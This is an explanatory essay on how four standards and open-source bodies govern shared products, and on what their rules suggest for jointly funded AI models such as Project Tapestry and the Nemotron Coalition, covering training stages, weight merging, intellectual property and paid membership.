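# What Unicode, the IETF, the W3C and the Linux Foundation Teach About Governing a Jointly Owned AI Model

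## What are these four bodies, and what would a jointly owned model be?

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Suppose ten organisations pay for one together: two ministries, three universities and five companies. One ministry wants more training text in a language with four million speakers, which leaves less room for the text the others want. One company wants the model to answer medical questions that one of the universities wants it to refuse. Another company has built a product on the current version and would be happy with no new version. All ten have paid for the model, so they need a rule for settling these disagreements.

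These four bodies have each spent between 26 and 40 years looking after something that rival companies share. The Unicode Consortium looks after text encoding, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) internet protocols, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) web standards, and the Linux Foundation open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. An AI model does not closely resemble a text encoding or an operating system, so their rules may not suit it.

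### The four bodies

Computers store text as numbers, so two machines can exchange a letter only if both use the same number for it. The Unicode Standard assigns each character one number, called a code point. Capital A, for example, is 41 in hexadecimal. The Unicode Consortium took over this work from an earlier working group in January 1991, and its purpose is to "extend, maintain, and promote the Unicode Standard" (McGowan, 2004, *A Summary of Unicode Consortium Procedures, Policies, Stability, and Public Access*). At the time, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a competing universal character set, which could have given the same characters different numbers. The two sides agreed on changes to both drafts during the summer and autumn of 1991, and the Unicode Consortium has kept its characters aligned with ISO's ever since.

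Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, brought the total to 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). Three of the new characters are currency signs, for the Maldivian rufiyaa, the UAE dirham and the Omani rial. The monetary authorities had approved these signs more than a year earlier, but the lack of a standard number held back their use. The Consortium has a very small staff, and its members do most of the technical work. Its *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) list eight full members, all companies (Adobe, Airbnb, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Translated), and four supporting members (India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the state of Tamil Nadu, Stanford, and the University of California, Berkeley). Anyone may propose a character. By the Consortium's own count, its software is available on 20 billion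 devices.

The IETF began in January 1986, when 21 people met in San Diego. It works on protocols, the rules machines use to exchange data on the internet, and its stated goal is "to make the Internet work better". It publishes numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). RFCs define email, the domain name system, which turns names into network addresses, and TLS, which encrypts traffic. The IETF has no members. Anyone can take part by signing up to a mailing list, and nearly 8,000 people now do. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. They decide by rough consensus, which means a proposal passes once the group has addressed every objection, even if some people still disagree. Nobody has to adopt the result, and the IETF disclaims any power to "control, or even patrol, the Internet".

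Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989, founded W3C at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 1994. According to its *History*, companies with growing investments in the web had urged W3C's creation, and the technology was changing so quickly that it needed a single coordinating body. W3C publishes the standards that people use to build websites and browsers, including HTML, which describes a page's structure, and CSS, which describes its look. It had more than 460 standards, according to MIT News, when it became its own non-profit organisation in January 2023. Until then, host institutions on three continents had employed its staff. W3C's *Who we are* lists 335 member organisations, about 50 staff and more than 14,700 participating developers at the start of 2026.

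Linus Torvalds began the Linux operating system in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. Its core, the kernel, manages a computer's hardware for every other program, and it runs on a significant share of the world's servers, smartphones and supercomputers. As more people contributed, the project became too large for volunteers to administer. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), who led IBM's Linux initiative, recalls in *How Does the Linux Foundation Work and What Does it Do?* that IBM, HP, Intel and others founded the Open Source Development Labs in 2000 to support Linux, and that a merger in 2007 turned the Labs into the Linux Foundation.

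The Linux Foundation handles events, finances and legal help for the programmers who write the kernel, but does not write the code itself. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, likens it to "the janitors of open source". Authority over the code lies with maintainers, who decide which changes enter their part of a project. On the largest projects, most maintainers work full-time for member companies. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 2,126 members and nearly 1,500 project communities, the best known of which is the kernel. A single kernel release, Linux 6.16, involved 2,057 developers.

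### Documents, databases and code

A standard is a document that others implement. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines it as an agreed description of how to do a certain thing, for those who want to do it, with no attempt to force or police its use. The benefit is interoperability, meaning that products from different makers work together. Browsers from two companies can share no code and still show the same page if both follow the same standards.

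The Unicode Consortium maintains Common Locale Data & Rules (CLDR), a reference database that software uses to look up how languages write dates, form plurals and sort words. Software makers build its entries into their products. The October 2026 release covers 100 languages fully enough for a complete user interface, and 85 more at lower levels.

With shared code, the participants write one implementation and all of them run it. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* describes how industry groups moved in this direction. Traditional groups put quality and agreement ahead of speed because they wrote specifications for hardware, where a wrong commitment is hard to undo. Software is easier to change. But an open-source licence lets every party change its own copy, and Biddle points out that products that worked together because they ran the same code may then stop doing so. Some groups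 therefore write a specification to go with the code. AllJoyn, a project for connecting devices, also tied certain patent and trademark licences to the specified version.

The IETF and W3C mainly publish documents, and the Linux kernel is code. Unicode publishes a standard, a collection of locale data called CLDR, and a code library called ICU that uses both. Of the Linux Foundation's projects, 72% produce software and 17% produce standards.

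A model is most like shared code, because anyone with a copy can run and alter it. It consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Kernel programmers can read, debate and replace a single line of code, but no line in a file of weights contains the model's ability to use Tamil or its caution about medicine. In practice, owners change such things by training the model further.

The ten organisations also could not each build a matching model from an agreed written standard. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how the developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, repeated one late stage of training with the data in different random orders, then averaged the resulting models. The runs produced different weights even though they used the same recipe and the same data. A protocol specification also allows for different programs, but it defines what they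 send each other, which is the part that matters. Nobody has an equivalent description for everything a model does.

### The stages of building a model

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. A group of owners that wants to undo an early decision completely therefore has to repeat all the training that came after it.

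The work starts with choosing data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source with the amount of text in it, the number of times the model goes through that text, and its share of the whole. Sources that the developers considered but left out are marked with a zero. Ten owners would have to negotiate over a similar table. Because the shares add up to 100%, adding the ministry's extra text would reduce someone else's share.

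Before training begins, the developers also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Each token has a number, and training fits the weights to those numbers, so changing the tokenizer later means retraining at least part of the model. If the tokenizer cuts one language into many small pieces, the model is slower and more expensive to use in that language. The owners choose the tokenizer before anyone has seen the model's output.

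Base training uses most of the data. According to the survey, OLMo 2's developers first trained it on about 5 trillion tokens, mainly from the web, and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix, partly to strengthen weak capabilities. For the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models in the survey, each run of this late stage used 50 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the first stage. The German-English model had three phases, the last of which extended the length of text it could handle. The result is a base model, which has had only this general training and hasn't yet been adapted to follow instructions or serve a particular use. The owners have to agree on the model's size, who supplies the computers, and what goes into the late-stage mixes. A member whose language the model was handling badly would have good reason to push for a larger share of those mixes.

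Post-training follows base training and shapes how the model behaves, including its manners, values and refusals. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a fully open model trained with AMD's chips, lists three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers; in direct preference optimisation, from pairs of answers with one marked as better; and in reinforcement learning, from rewards for good results. Somebody has to write the examples and mark the better answers, and this is where the company and the university would have their argument about medical questions. Because post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than base-training data, the owners could avoid the argument by sharing the base model and post-training it separately, though they would then own less in common.

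Evaluation means testing the model during training and, above all, before release. Instella-MoE reports an average score of 76.7 for its base model and 73.2 for its final model, each on a different set of tests. A single developer can choose the tests and accept the resulting average, but ten owners would have to agree on which tests to include and whether a gain in one language may offset a loss in another.

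The owners would then choose what to release and on what terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open Swiss model, describes an extensive release: the final weights, saved copies from earlier stages of training (checkpoints), the tokenizer, the training and evaluation code, and the datasets. The licence, Apache 2.0, is permissive and allows commercial use. Downloaders must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and this step also gives the developers a way to send them updates. Publishing the weights is the hardest decision in the whole process to reverse, because people who have downloaded them keep their copies.

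### Open weights, joint building and joint control

People often confuse these three arrangements. In the simplest, one company releases open weights, as the French company Mistral did with Mistral-7B. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, then trained a copy of Mistral-7B further to make Zephyr. A model made this way is called a derivative model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes the chain from Mistral-7B to Zephyr step by step. Because the weights were open, the Zephyr team could do what it liked with its copy, but it had no say in what Mistral built next.

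Several parties can also build a model together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce an openly licensed language model. An agreement to build one version settles who provides the data, computers and labour, but it can leave open whether there will be a second version and who decides on it.

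Under joint control, the parties also decide together on later versions. Garrido-Merchán builds on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that they hold in common. On this view, what makes something a commons is who has the right to decide. Private owners have that right in a market and a regulator has it under state control, while in a commons most of the people affected by the rules can help change them. Weights differ from fish in that copying them leaves no less for anyone else, but Garrido-Merchán argues that hosting, documentation and upkeep do run short, and somebody must provide them. That seems right, and it explains why a permissive licence alone is not enough. The licence lets people copy a finished version but does not settle who will pay for and direct the next one.

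A shared model is a foundation model that several organisations own or maintain together. Project Tapestry and the Nemotron Coalition, both begun in 2026, are attempts to work on a model jointly, but how much control their participants share has to be assessed separately for each. In the Linux Foundation's report for 2025, Zemlin wrote that powerful open models had emerged but there had been no "Linux" of AI models to compete with the large proprietary systems.

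### Three tests

*Representation* concerns whether the people who depend on a product can have their needs reflected in it, even if they have paid nothing. Speakers of a minority language rely on Unicode whether or not anyone speaks for them at its meetings. The corresponding danger is capture, in which one member or a small group controls a shared body for its own ends.

*Blocking and leaving* covers what a member can do after losing an argument. At the W3C, it can file a formal objection, which is recorded and must be answered before the decision can stand. With open-source code, it can start a fork by copying the code and developing the copy separately. The two belong in one test because a member that can leave easily has less need of a veto, and the other members have more reason to listen to it.

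A product has backward *compatibility* if what worked with an old version still works with the new one. Some bodies guarantee part of this through a stability policy, a published promise that certain things will never change in later versions. McGowan explains that under Unicode's policy, a character never moves, disappears or changes its name once it is in the standard. Unicode can keep that promise and still grow because a new character takes an unused number, which doesn't affect existing characters. Further training of an AI model, however, adjusts weights that its existing answers also depend on, so a company with a product built on the old version may find that some of those answers have changed.

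## Who is building models jointly today, and how are they run?

Of the projects begun in 2026, Project Tapestry comes closest to the example of ten organisations paying for one model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, launched it in April. Tapestry's partners plan to train a single base model together, while each keeps its own data and owns whatever it builds from the base. The Nemotron Coalition, which the chip maker Nvidia announced in March, also brings several organisations together around one base model, but Nvidia supplies the computers and keeps much more of the control.

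### How Tapestry is designed

Open weights let anyone adapt a finished model, but Yann LeCun, chief science advisor to the AI Alliance, argues on its *Project Tapestry* page that a few companies still control the data and the design decisions.

About 30 researchers and institutional partners worked on a first design for Project Tapestry in Paris in May 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Christopher Nguyen, who heads the company Aitomatic, described it as "N+1", meaning one shared base plus a separate model for each of the N partners. In each round of training, a central coordinator sends every partner a copy of the base. Each partner trains its copy further on its own data and computers for hundreds or thousands of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The partner then subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and sends back only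 the difference, called a weight delta. The coordinator checks the deltas, combines them, adds the result to the base and sends out the new version.

In the simplest version of this, the new base is

W + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₙΔₙ

where W is the old base, Δ₁ to Δₙ are the partners' deltas, and a₁ to aₙ are shares that add up to 1. If two partners send deltas of the same size, one with a share of 0.5 moves the base five times as far as one with a share of 0.1. Whoever sets the shares therefore has a lot of power over what the model becomes.

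A reference document from Project Tapestry (2026) compares this with training in a single data centre, where the machines exchange results every step or every few steps over very fast links. Partners that exchange deltas only occasionally can use the public internet, and they expose less of their data. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates a model produces at a single step, but this is harder with a delta because it blends the effects of many steps.

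The risk remains because each delta still comes from the partner's data. The Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports that Dean Wampler of IBM, who co-leads the architecture, listed memorisation of private data among the hard problems at a meeting in New York. Even if a partner's files never left its building, other people's copies of the model could output pieces of text from them.

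Partners would not all have to contribute data in the same way. The Paris workshop considered four arrangements:

- open data that anyone may use
- data that the consortium may train on but not pass on
- data that stays on the partner's computers, with only model updates going back
- data that a partner uses solely for its own model, which the consortium never sees

Each partner would also do its own post-training, safety work and deployment, so the company and the university from the earlier example could settle medical questions separately. The ministry could train on as much text in its language as it liked. But all ten would still have to agree on the base, and now also on how much each delta counts.

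### Reviewing and undoing a contribution

Wampler proposed borrowing practices from open-source software. Reviewers with rights like a maintainer's would examine contributions. The project would keep a versioned history of them and could roll back a single delta that turned out to be harmful.

Kernel maintainers can judge code by reading it, but reviewers of a weight delta have to add it to a copy of the base model and test the result. So reviewing contributions to a model mostly means choosing the tests and the passing score.

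The project has a small working version of such a rule. In Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a prototype that runs on a tiny model, the coordinator can reject deltas that fall below a quality floor and can cap any one participant's influence. Its developers don't claim that this amounts to governance for a real model. Somebody would have to set the floor and the cap, and neither choice is neutral. If most of the tests were in English, a delta that improved the model's Tamil might fall below the floor. A cap protects small partners, but a partner that supplied half the computing power would get less than half the influence, and might be tempted to join as two organisations.

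Rolling back a delta is harder than rolling back code. Suppose a partner's delta enters the base in round 5, and in round 8 the others learn that the partner had no right to use the data it was trained on. The coordinator can subtract that delta from the current base. But the deltas of rounds 6 and 7 were trained from models that already contained it, so some of its influence would remain. Removing it completely would mean restarting from the base before round 5.

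Hector Liu, who presented the K2 family of models at the workshop, argued that developers must be able to trace each saved version of a model back to its training data, in case a government or community later wants the influence of a particular collection removed. Such records would show the partners which saved version to restart from, though they would still have to pay for the retraining.

### The first training runs

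Tapestry completed its first milestone, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen, a publicly funded model builder in India; Monash University in Australia; and sites in Sydney and Virginia. In two proofs of concept, they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving any training data. The next milestone is supposed to go "from two nodes to many", which suggests these runs joined sites in pairs.

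When the experimenters halved the number of times the sites merged their weights, but kept the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is probably because each copy adapts to its own data between merges, so copies that train apart for longer differ more and work less well when combined. The Alliance's summary gives neither the size of the models nor the measure that got worse, so this figure may not hold for a large model.

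Even so, the result is a problem for the design, because more frequent merging requires better network connections from every partner and leaves each of them less time to work independently. It also puts fewer steps into each delta, which weakens the protection for private data. Before these runs, Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* had listed how often partners should contribute, and who decides, as open questions. How often they contribute now looks likely to affect both the quality of the model and which partners can keep up.

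Unequal computing power also caused trouble. The Indian site had more processors and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of Australia's updates, so its model had little chance to learn from Australia's. A small country's university could be left out in the same way, even if the rules gave it a generous share, because its updates would arrive after the others had finished. The faster partners could wait, but their expensive processors would sit idle. They could also lend the slower site some capacity, but it would then depend on them.

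The system coped well with interruptions. When one site dropped off, the other kept training with the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit. A power cut at one partner would not stop the project, and presumably a partner leaving the project wouldn't either.

The Alliance also published a result that was unfavorable to it. Further training on culturally specific text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how the model behaved in open-ended use.

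The Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026) scheduled Milestone One for September to November, with OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA also joining. As of 5 November, no headline on the AI Alliance blog had announced results from it. The roadmap schedules a small base model, trained from scratch, for the end of 2026. The partners would attempt a model of the most capable class in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if they have found enough computing power, data and money.

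### Who makes the rules at Tapestry

The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists eight provisional work groups, which anyone can ask to join. Four would handle most of the disputes between the ten organisations. Data Governance covers which data may affect the shared weights and on what terms. Base Model Training designs the training rounds and the merging. Evaluation and Certification sets the evidence required before a model is released. Governance and Participation is to work out decision rights and credit for contributions, according to Project Tapestry's *Work Groups*.

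Contributors to the Project Tapestry code repository already license their code under Apache 2.0, and documents and data under other permissive licences. They also sign off each contribution under the Developer Certificate of Origin, which began with the Linux kernel and states that they have the right to submit the work. These ordinary open-source rules cover what others may do with a contribution, but not whether the coordinator should merge a delta that four partners want and one opposes.

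The project's main principle for such conflicts is what Nguyen calls "anti-capture". Partners should not lose what they rely on because somebody else has changed strategy, and Nguyen wants both the architecture and the contracts to guarantee this. The architecture protects the data and the copy of the model that a partner already holds, but it does much less to protect the partner's say over the next base. A group that controlled the coordinator could give another partner's deltas a share close to zero. That partner could keep its old copy but would lose its part in the shared model. Only a rule about who controls the coordinator, and how the other partners can replace them, would prevent that.

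The roadmap's June 2026 stage included a steering committee to form the consortium, and its September stage included initial governance and a legal entity. By 5 November, no charter had been announced in the blog's headlines. The rules on data were also unfinished, since one task for Milestone One was to turn version 0.1 of the requirements into a framework that partners could sign. The Alliance itself now has two legal bodies, a public-benefit organisation and an association that, as the AI Alliance explained in August, can raise money for projects such as Tapestry.

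The organisers deliberately started technical work before writing a charter, because they did not want to spend years designing a perfect institution first. That choice has some merit, since anyone writing a charter in May would have had to guess how much the frequency of merging matters. But the earliest participants gain experience and influence before there are rules for sharing them. BharatGen already co-leads the work on distributed training. The AI Alliance noted in June that IBM employs both Wampler and the Alliance's chair, Anthony Annunziata. None of this shows that anyone has captured the project, but newcomers would have good reason to ask for a written charter before they commit data or money.

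### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia's coalition has eight founding members besides Nvidia itself. The announcement from Nvidia (2026) describes what most of them are expected to bring:

- Mistral AI develops the first base model together with Nvidia.
- Black Forest Labs brings expertise in models that handle images and video.
- Cursor, which makes a programming tool, supplies performance requirements and test data from real use.
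- LangChain works on agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out long tasks.
- Sarvam, an Indian company, contributes its work on language and speech.
- Perplexity offers experience in developing models, Reflection AI in building dependable open systems, and Thinking Machines Lab collaborates on data.

Nvidia trains the model on its own cloud service. The members' data, tests and expertise go mainly into post-training and later development. Nvidia has promised to release the result openly, and plans to use it as the foundation for Nemotron 4, its own family of models.

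The announcement contains no rules on voting or ownership. It doesn't cover what happens if Cursor and Sarvam want different things from post-training, or whether the members can commission a second model if Nvidia loses interest. In the legal notice at the end, Nvidia reserves "sole discretion" over the development, release and timing of its products. Companies routinely put such notices in announcements to investors, so this one reveals little about how Nvidia treats its partners. Still, nothing in the document gives the members a right to overrule Nvidia.

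The coalition is therefore building a model jointly, but Nvidia mainly controls the work. Nvidia pays for the computers and can settle arguments quickly, while the members can go on developing their own competing products. An open release would also let any member adapt the model without asking Nvidia, but they would still depend on Nvidia to build the next version. Tapestry's partners depend less on their coordinator, because they bring their own computers and could in principle continue without it.

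### BigScience and the publicly funded projects

An earlier joint project, BigScience, released its BLOOM language model in 2022. It had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised the supercomputer time. People took part to learn skills, publish research or help the open-source community. Hugging Face later ran a similar collaboration, BigCode, with the software company ServiceNow to build models that write code.

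BigScience showed that a very large and scattered group can finish a model, but the evidence on keeping a group together afterwards is less encouraging. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face's hosting platform which found that developers gather around a new model when it comes out and soon move on to a newer one. Open-source programs tend to build stable communities that fix faults and add features for years, while models tend to attract users who ask for help or documentation and seldom improve the model itself. If a shared model followed this pattern, its owners could not count on volunteers to build the second version and would have to pay people to do it.

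Linåker and colleagues also interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects. Collaboration was selective and centralised in the early stages and broadened after release, so outsiders mostly join after the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as the choice of tokenizer and the main training data, have been made. A few projects try to open the early stages as well. Marin, for instance, develops its models the way open-source programmers develop code, with public proposals for changes and community review.

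Public institutions have taken a steadier route. Apertus, the Swiss open model, comes from the federal technology institutes EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, is an EU-funded project of European universities, companies and computing centres. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL told the Tapestry workshop that the Apertus team had learned that a coalition needs a clear reason to exist beyond producing one more model, must keep expectations realistic, and should build data and testing systems that will also serve later models. Apertus has since reached version 1.5. But its main partners are all in Switzerland and have worked under one national initiative, which is an easier starting point than Tapestry's mixture of governments, universities and companies.

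### Is a consortium inevitable?

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, that companies will eventually have to fund open models together. The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. A company that has spent that much can earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away, so Lambert expects fewer companies to release their best models. Meta had already shifted its focus away from its open Llama models, and Lambert thought several Chinese developers would struggle to pay for continued growth.

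Nvidia can afford to support open models because it profits when others buy chips to run them. Lambert sees several ways this support could end. A very successful Nemotron might compete with the AI companies that are Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers might design their own chips, which would cut the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or Nvidia might build a model so capable that the company decided not to share it.

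More businesses are coming to depend on open models that they could not afford to build. Lambert expects that many of them would pay a tenth of the cost of a leading model, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. For a model that cost $2 billion, those shares would be $200 million and $40 million. In return, the funders might get a say in decisions such as the model's size, or early access to prepare their own tools.

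Lambert's first instinct is still that such a consortium would fail, because training a model takes intense focus, every part has to fit with the rest, and the developers need to pursue their own vision instead of serving every possible user. This objection gets stronger as the consortium grows. Going from ten funders to fifty cuts each one's share of the cost by four fifths, but adds forty organisations with their own wishes for the model.

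Lambert believes economic pressure makes a consortium inevitable. The argument is convincing that many companies will want one, but less convincing that they will pay for it. If the finished model is open, a company can save its $40 million and wait for the release, and if enough companies do this, there will be no release. Early access solves this problem only if companies think it is worth the $40 million. Lambert also expects many companies to keep releasing smaller open models, which may be good enough for some businesses. "Inevitable" therefore seems too strong, though rising costs make joint funding more likely than it was when a single company could easily pay for an open model.

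Lambert's funders would be paying partly for a say in the model's development. The two projects begun in 2026 differ greatly in how much say they offer.

| Decision | Tapestry: shared base | Tapestry: a partner's own model | Nemotron Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each partner chooses what to offer; the Data Governance group is drafting the common rules | The partner | Members offer data; the announcement has no rule for choosing among the offers |
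| Training | The Base Model Training group designs the rounds; its early plans left open who sets the merging schedule | The partner | Nvidia and Mistral AI develop the first base model on Nvidia's cloud |
| Release | The Evaluation and Certification group sets the tests; no announced charter names who gives final approval | The partner | Nvidia, which has promised an open release |
| Next version | The Governance and Participation group has the task of defining decision rights | The partner, which can build on a new shared base or keep the old one | Nvidia decides on its Nemotron family; the announcement gives members no vote |

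## Who owns and pays for the shared product, and does paying buy control?

The companies that Lambert expects to fund an open model would want something in return, but at the four older bodies they would not get ownership. Under the Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024), no member has any right to the foundation's property, except for rights it kept in work it contributed. A member that resigns gets no refund. If the foundation closes, its directors pass whatever is left to organisations that will further its purposes. Members pay for influence over what a body does next, and how much they get depends heavily on which body they join.

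### Who holds the rights

Rivals that share a product have to settle the copyright, trademark and patent rights in it. Copyright covers the copying of a text or program, and a trademark covers its name. A patent covers an invention, so its owner can stop people from using the idea even if they wrote all their own code.

The Unicode Consortium holds the copyright in its standard and data, and the Unicode trademark. Its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the data files and software, as long as the copyright notice stays with them. The Consortium has guarded the text of the standard more closely. At a meeting in April 2026, Ken Whistler, one of the standard's editors, explained why the PDF had a password. In the early days, when the standard was contentious, people worried that somebody might circulate an altered copy and pass it off as the real one. Now that so many products implement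 the standard, this is no longer a concern, and the editors want to drop the password.

The IETF has no members who could own anything, so since 2005 a separate body, the IETF Trust, has held its copyrights and trademarks. Authors keep the copyright in what they write but give the Trust a broad licence to publish it and let others build on it. The patent rules are looser, though participants must disclose patents they know of that cover their contributions. One IETF disclosure form lists a patent application and a contact for anyone who wants a licence. The owner may still charge for that licence, and the group working on the protocol can take this into account when choosing a design.

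W3C asks for more. Under its patent policy, adopted in 2004, an organisation that joins a working group promises a royalty-free licence to any of its patents that are essential to the resulting standard. The licence covers everyone who implements the standard, including non-members. A participant can exclude a particular patent, but only if it says so by an early deadline, while the group can still design around the patent.

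Contributors to the Linux kernel, or their employers, own the copyright in their code, and all license it under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a modified kernel must offer the source code on the same terms. Torvalds owns the Linux trademark, but neither he nor the Linux Foundation can change the kernel's licence unless thousands of people agree. Companies can also join the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to assert their patents against Linux.

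No member of any of these bodies can buy the product and close it. The kernel has the strongest protection because its developers would have great difficulty replacing its licence, whereas the Unicode Consortium could choose different terms for future versions. The same difficulty would apply if the kernel's licence turned out to have a serious flaw.

### What a fee buys

The Unicode Consortium's only income is dues and donations, according to its *Appendix B*. Its *Membership Levels* lists its current dues. The figures for Linux Foundation dues are from 2016, when Information Age reported them in *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*.

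| Membership | Dues per year | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode, full | $50,000 | One vote in technical committees, and a vote for the board |
| Unicode, supporting | $20,000 | Half a vote in technical committees, none for the board |
| Unicode, associate | $5,000 | Takes part in technical work without a vote |
| W3C | Depends on the organisation's size and country | One vote |
| IETF | No membership | No votes to buy |
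| Linux Foundation, Platinum | $500,000 (2016) | Appoints one director, up to a total of 20 |
| Linux Foundation, Gold | $100,000 (2016) | Helps elect three directors |

Only full members choose Unicode's board, and all of them are companies. A technical vote costs slightly less at the supporting rate, and non-profit organisations can ask for a discount.

Few of these votes may be represented at any one meeting. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), only 4.5 of ten votes were present when its technical committee met on 21–23 April 2026. The eight full members have one vote each, and the four other voting members have half a vote each. The votes present belonged to Adobe (by proxy), Apple, Google, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The quorum was 2.25 votes, half the total held by members that attend regularly, so two full members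 and one supporting member could have met it.

This small group made decisions for everyone who uses Unicode. On the first day, it reserved a code point for the Belarusian ruble sign, moved two Bengali characters to new code points before their release, and removed a Mongolian letter from Unicode 18.0. According to the minutes, the group reached these decisions by consensus, after working groups had prepared recommendations and non-voters had joined the discussion. The committee also agreed to add a note to a Devanagari letter to reflect comments from the Indian government, whose ministry was not among the voting members present. So an absent member can have influence, and low attendance may mean that the others are content to leave the work to specialists. But if those present had disagreed and voted, four American companies would have held 4 of the 4.5 votes.

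At W3C, a large browser maker and a small charity each have one vote. Related companies share a single vote in elections, so a corporate group can't gain votes by enrolling its subsidiaries. The same rule would stop a partner in a shared model from joining twice to get around a cap on its influence.

The IETF goes further by randomly selecting the people who choose its leaders. Each year, people who have taken part recently enough can volunteer for its nominating committee. A published formula picks ten voting members using public random numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check the draw. The committee chooses the IETF's chair and the people who approve its standards, subject to confirmation by another body. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer. If one company employed 40% of the volunteers, a purely random draw would give it four seats on average, but the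 rule would cap it at two.

The IETF funds its administration with money from the Internet Society, meeting fees and sponsors. Companies also pay engineers to write drafts, attend meetings and answer objections, and this is how money has the most influence there. The IETF doesn't hold votes, so a company that sends 50 engineers can't outvote a lone volunteer, but it can do far more of the work.

### Separating the money from the code

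Every Platinum member's director on the Linux Foundation's board must be an employee, officer or director of that member. The board controls the budget, appoints the officers and sets the dues. It can also expel a member by majority vote, after giving the member 15 days' notice and a chance to be heard. The maintainers, rather than the board, decide which code enters the kernel.

The Linux Foundation uses the same division for many of its newer projects. *LF Deep Learning Foundation Announces Project Contribution Process* explains that projects run their own technical governance while a governing board allocates the shared resources. The foundation keeps the rules on technical oversight for x402, a payments project, in a separate charter. But the division isn't always complete. The charter of LF Edge (2021), a group of projects for computing close to where data is produced, lets each top-tier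 member appoint a representative to the governing board and to any committee. General members elect one board representative for every ten general members, up to a maximum of three representatives.

A dispute in 2016 showed how much power the paying side has over its half of the arrangement. Individuals who paid $99 a year had elected two of the Linux Foundation's directors. On 15 January, the board removed that right from the bylaws. A few months earlier, Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which provides legal services to free-software projects, had announced that she would stand for election. According to LWN's *Garrett*, a summary of a blog post by the programmer Matthew Garrett, the new bylaws still permitted directors from outside the corporate membership but no longer required them. The Register (2016) reported that Garrett suspected the change was meant to keep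 a particular person off the board.

Zemlin denied that the balance had changed. In Linux Today's *Jim Zemlin Responds to Linux Foundation Governance Change Allegations*, he pointed out that the same people were still directors, since the board had kept both community representatives in at-large seats. A director posting as glikely (2016), in *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws*, defended the vote, saying that individual membership had not represented developers well and that the change had been under discussion for years. Sandler did not blame her candidacy for the change. In Network World's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*, she said the foundation had always been clear that its funders controlled the board.

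The timing looks bad but does not prove the motive. Directors chosen mostly by companies could abolish the vote of the people who paid $99 without those people's consent. The kernel's maintainers kept their authority over the code, which remained separate from control of the foundation. For a shared model, a seat reserved for universities or language communities would be much safer if removing it required the agreement of the group it represents.

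The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed on 9 December 2025, is a more recent test. It looks after software for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) says that Anthropic donated MCP, Block donated an agent called goose, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. It also says that a governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep full control of the protocol's technical direction.

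A Platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000 a year on top of Linux Foundation membership, and the foundation lists all eight seats as taken. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets a member nominate a candidate for a shared board seat. Silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. Universities, charities and government bodies can join free if the foundation approves them, but they get no vote. One early reader, replying to Cornejo (2025) in the W3C mailing list thread *Agentic AI Foundation*, thought the foundation looked like "a pay for access model".

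The Agentic AI Foundation's board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member, according to the board's chair, David Nalley of Amazon (Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The foundation's *Project Proposals* requires a new project to win a majority of the whole committee, or five of the eight votes, and then final approval from the board, so the same eight companies are represented at both stages. The foundation had 190 members in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), so about 4% of the members control which projects get in.

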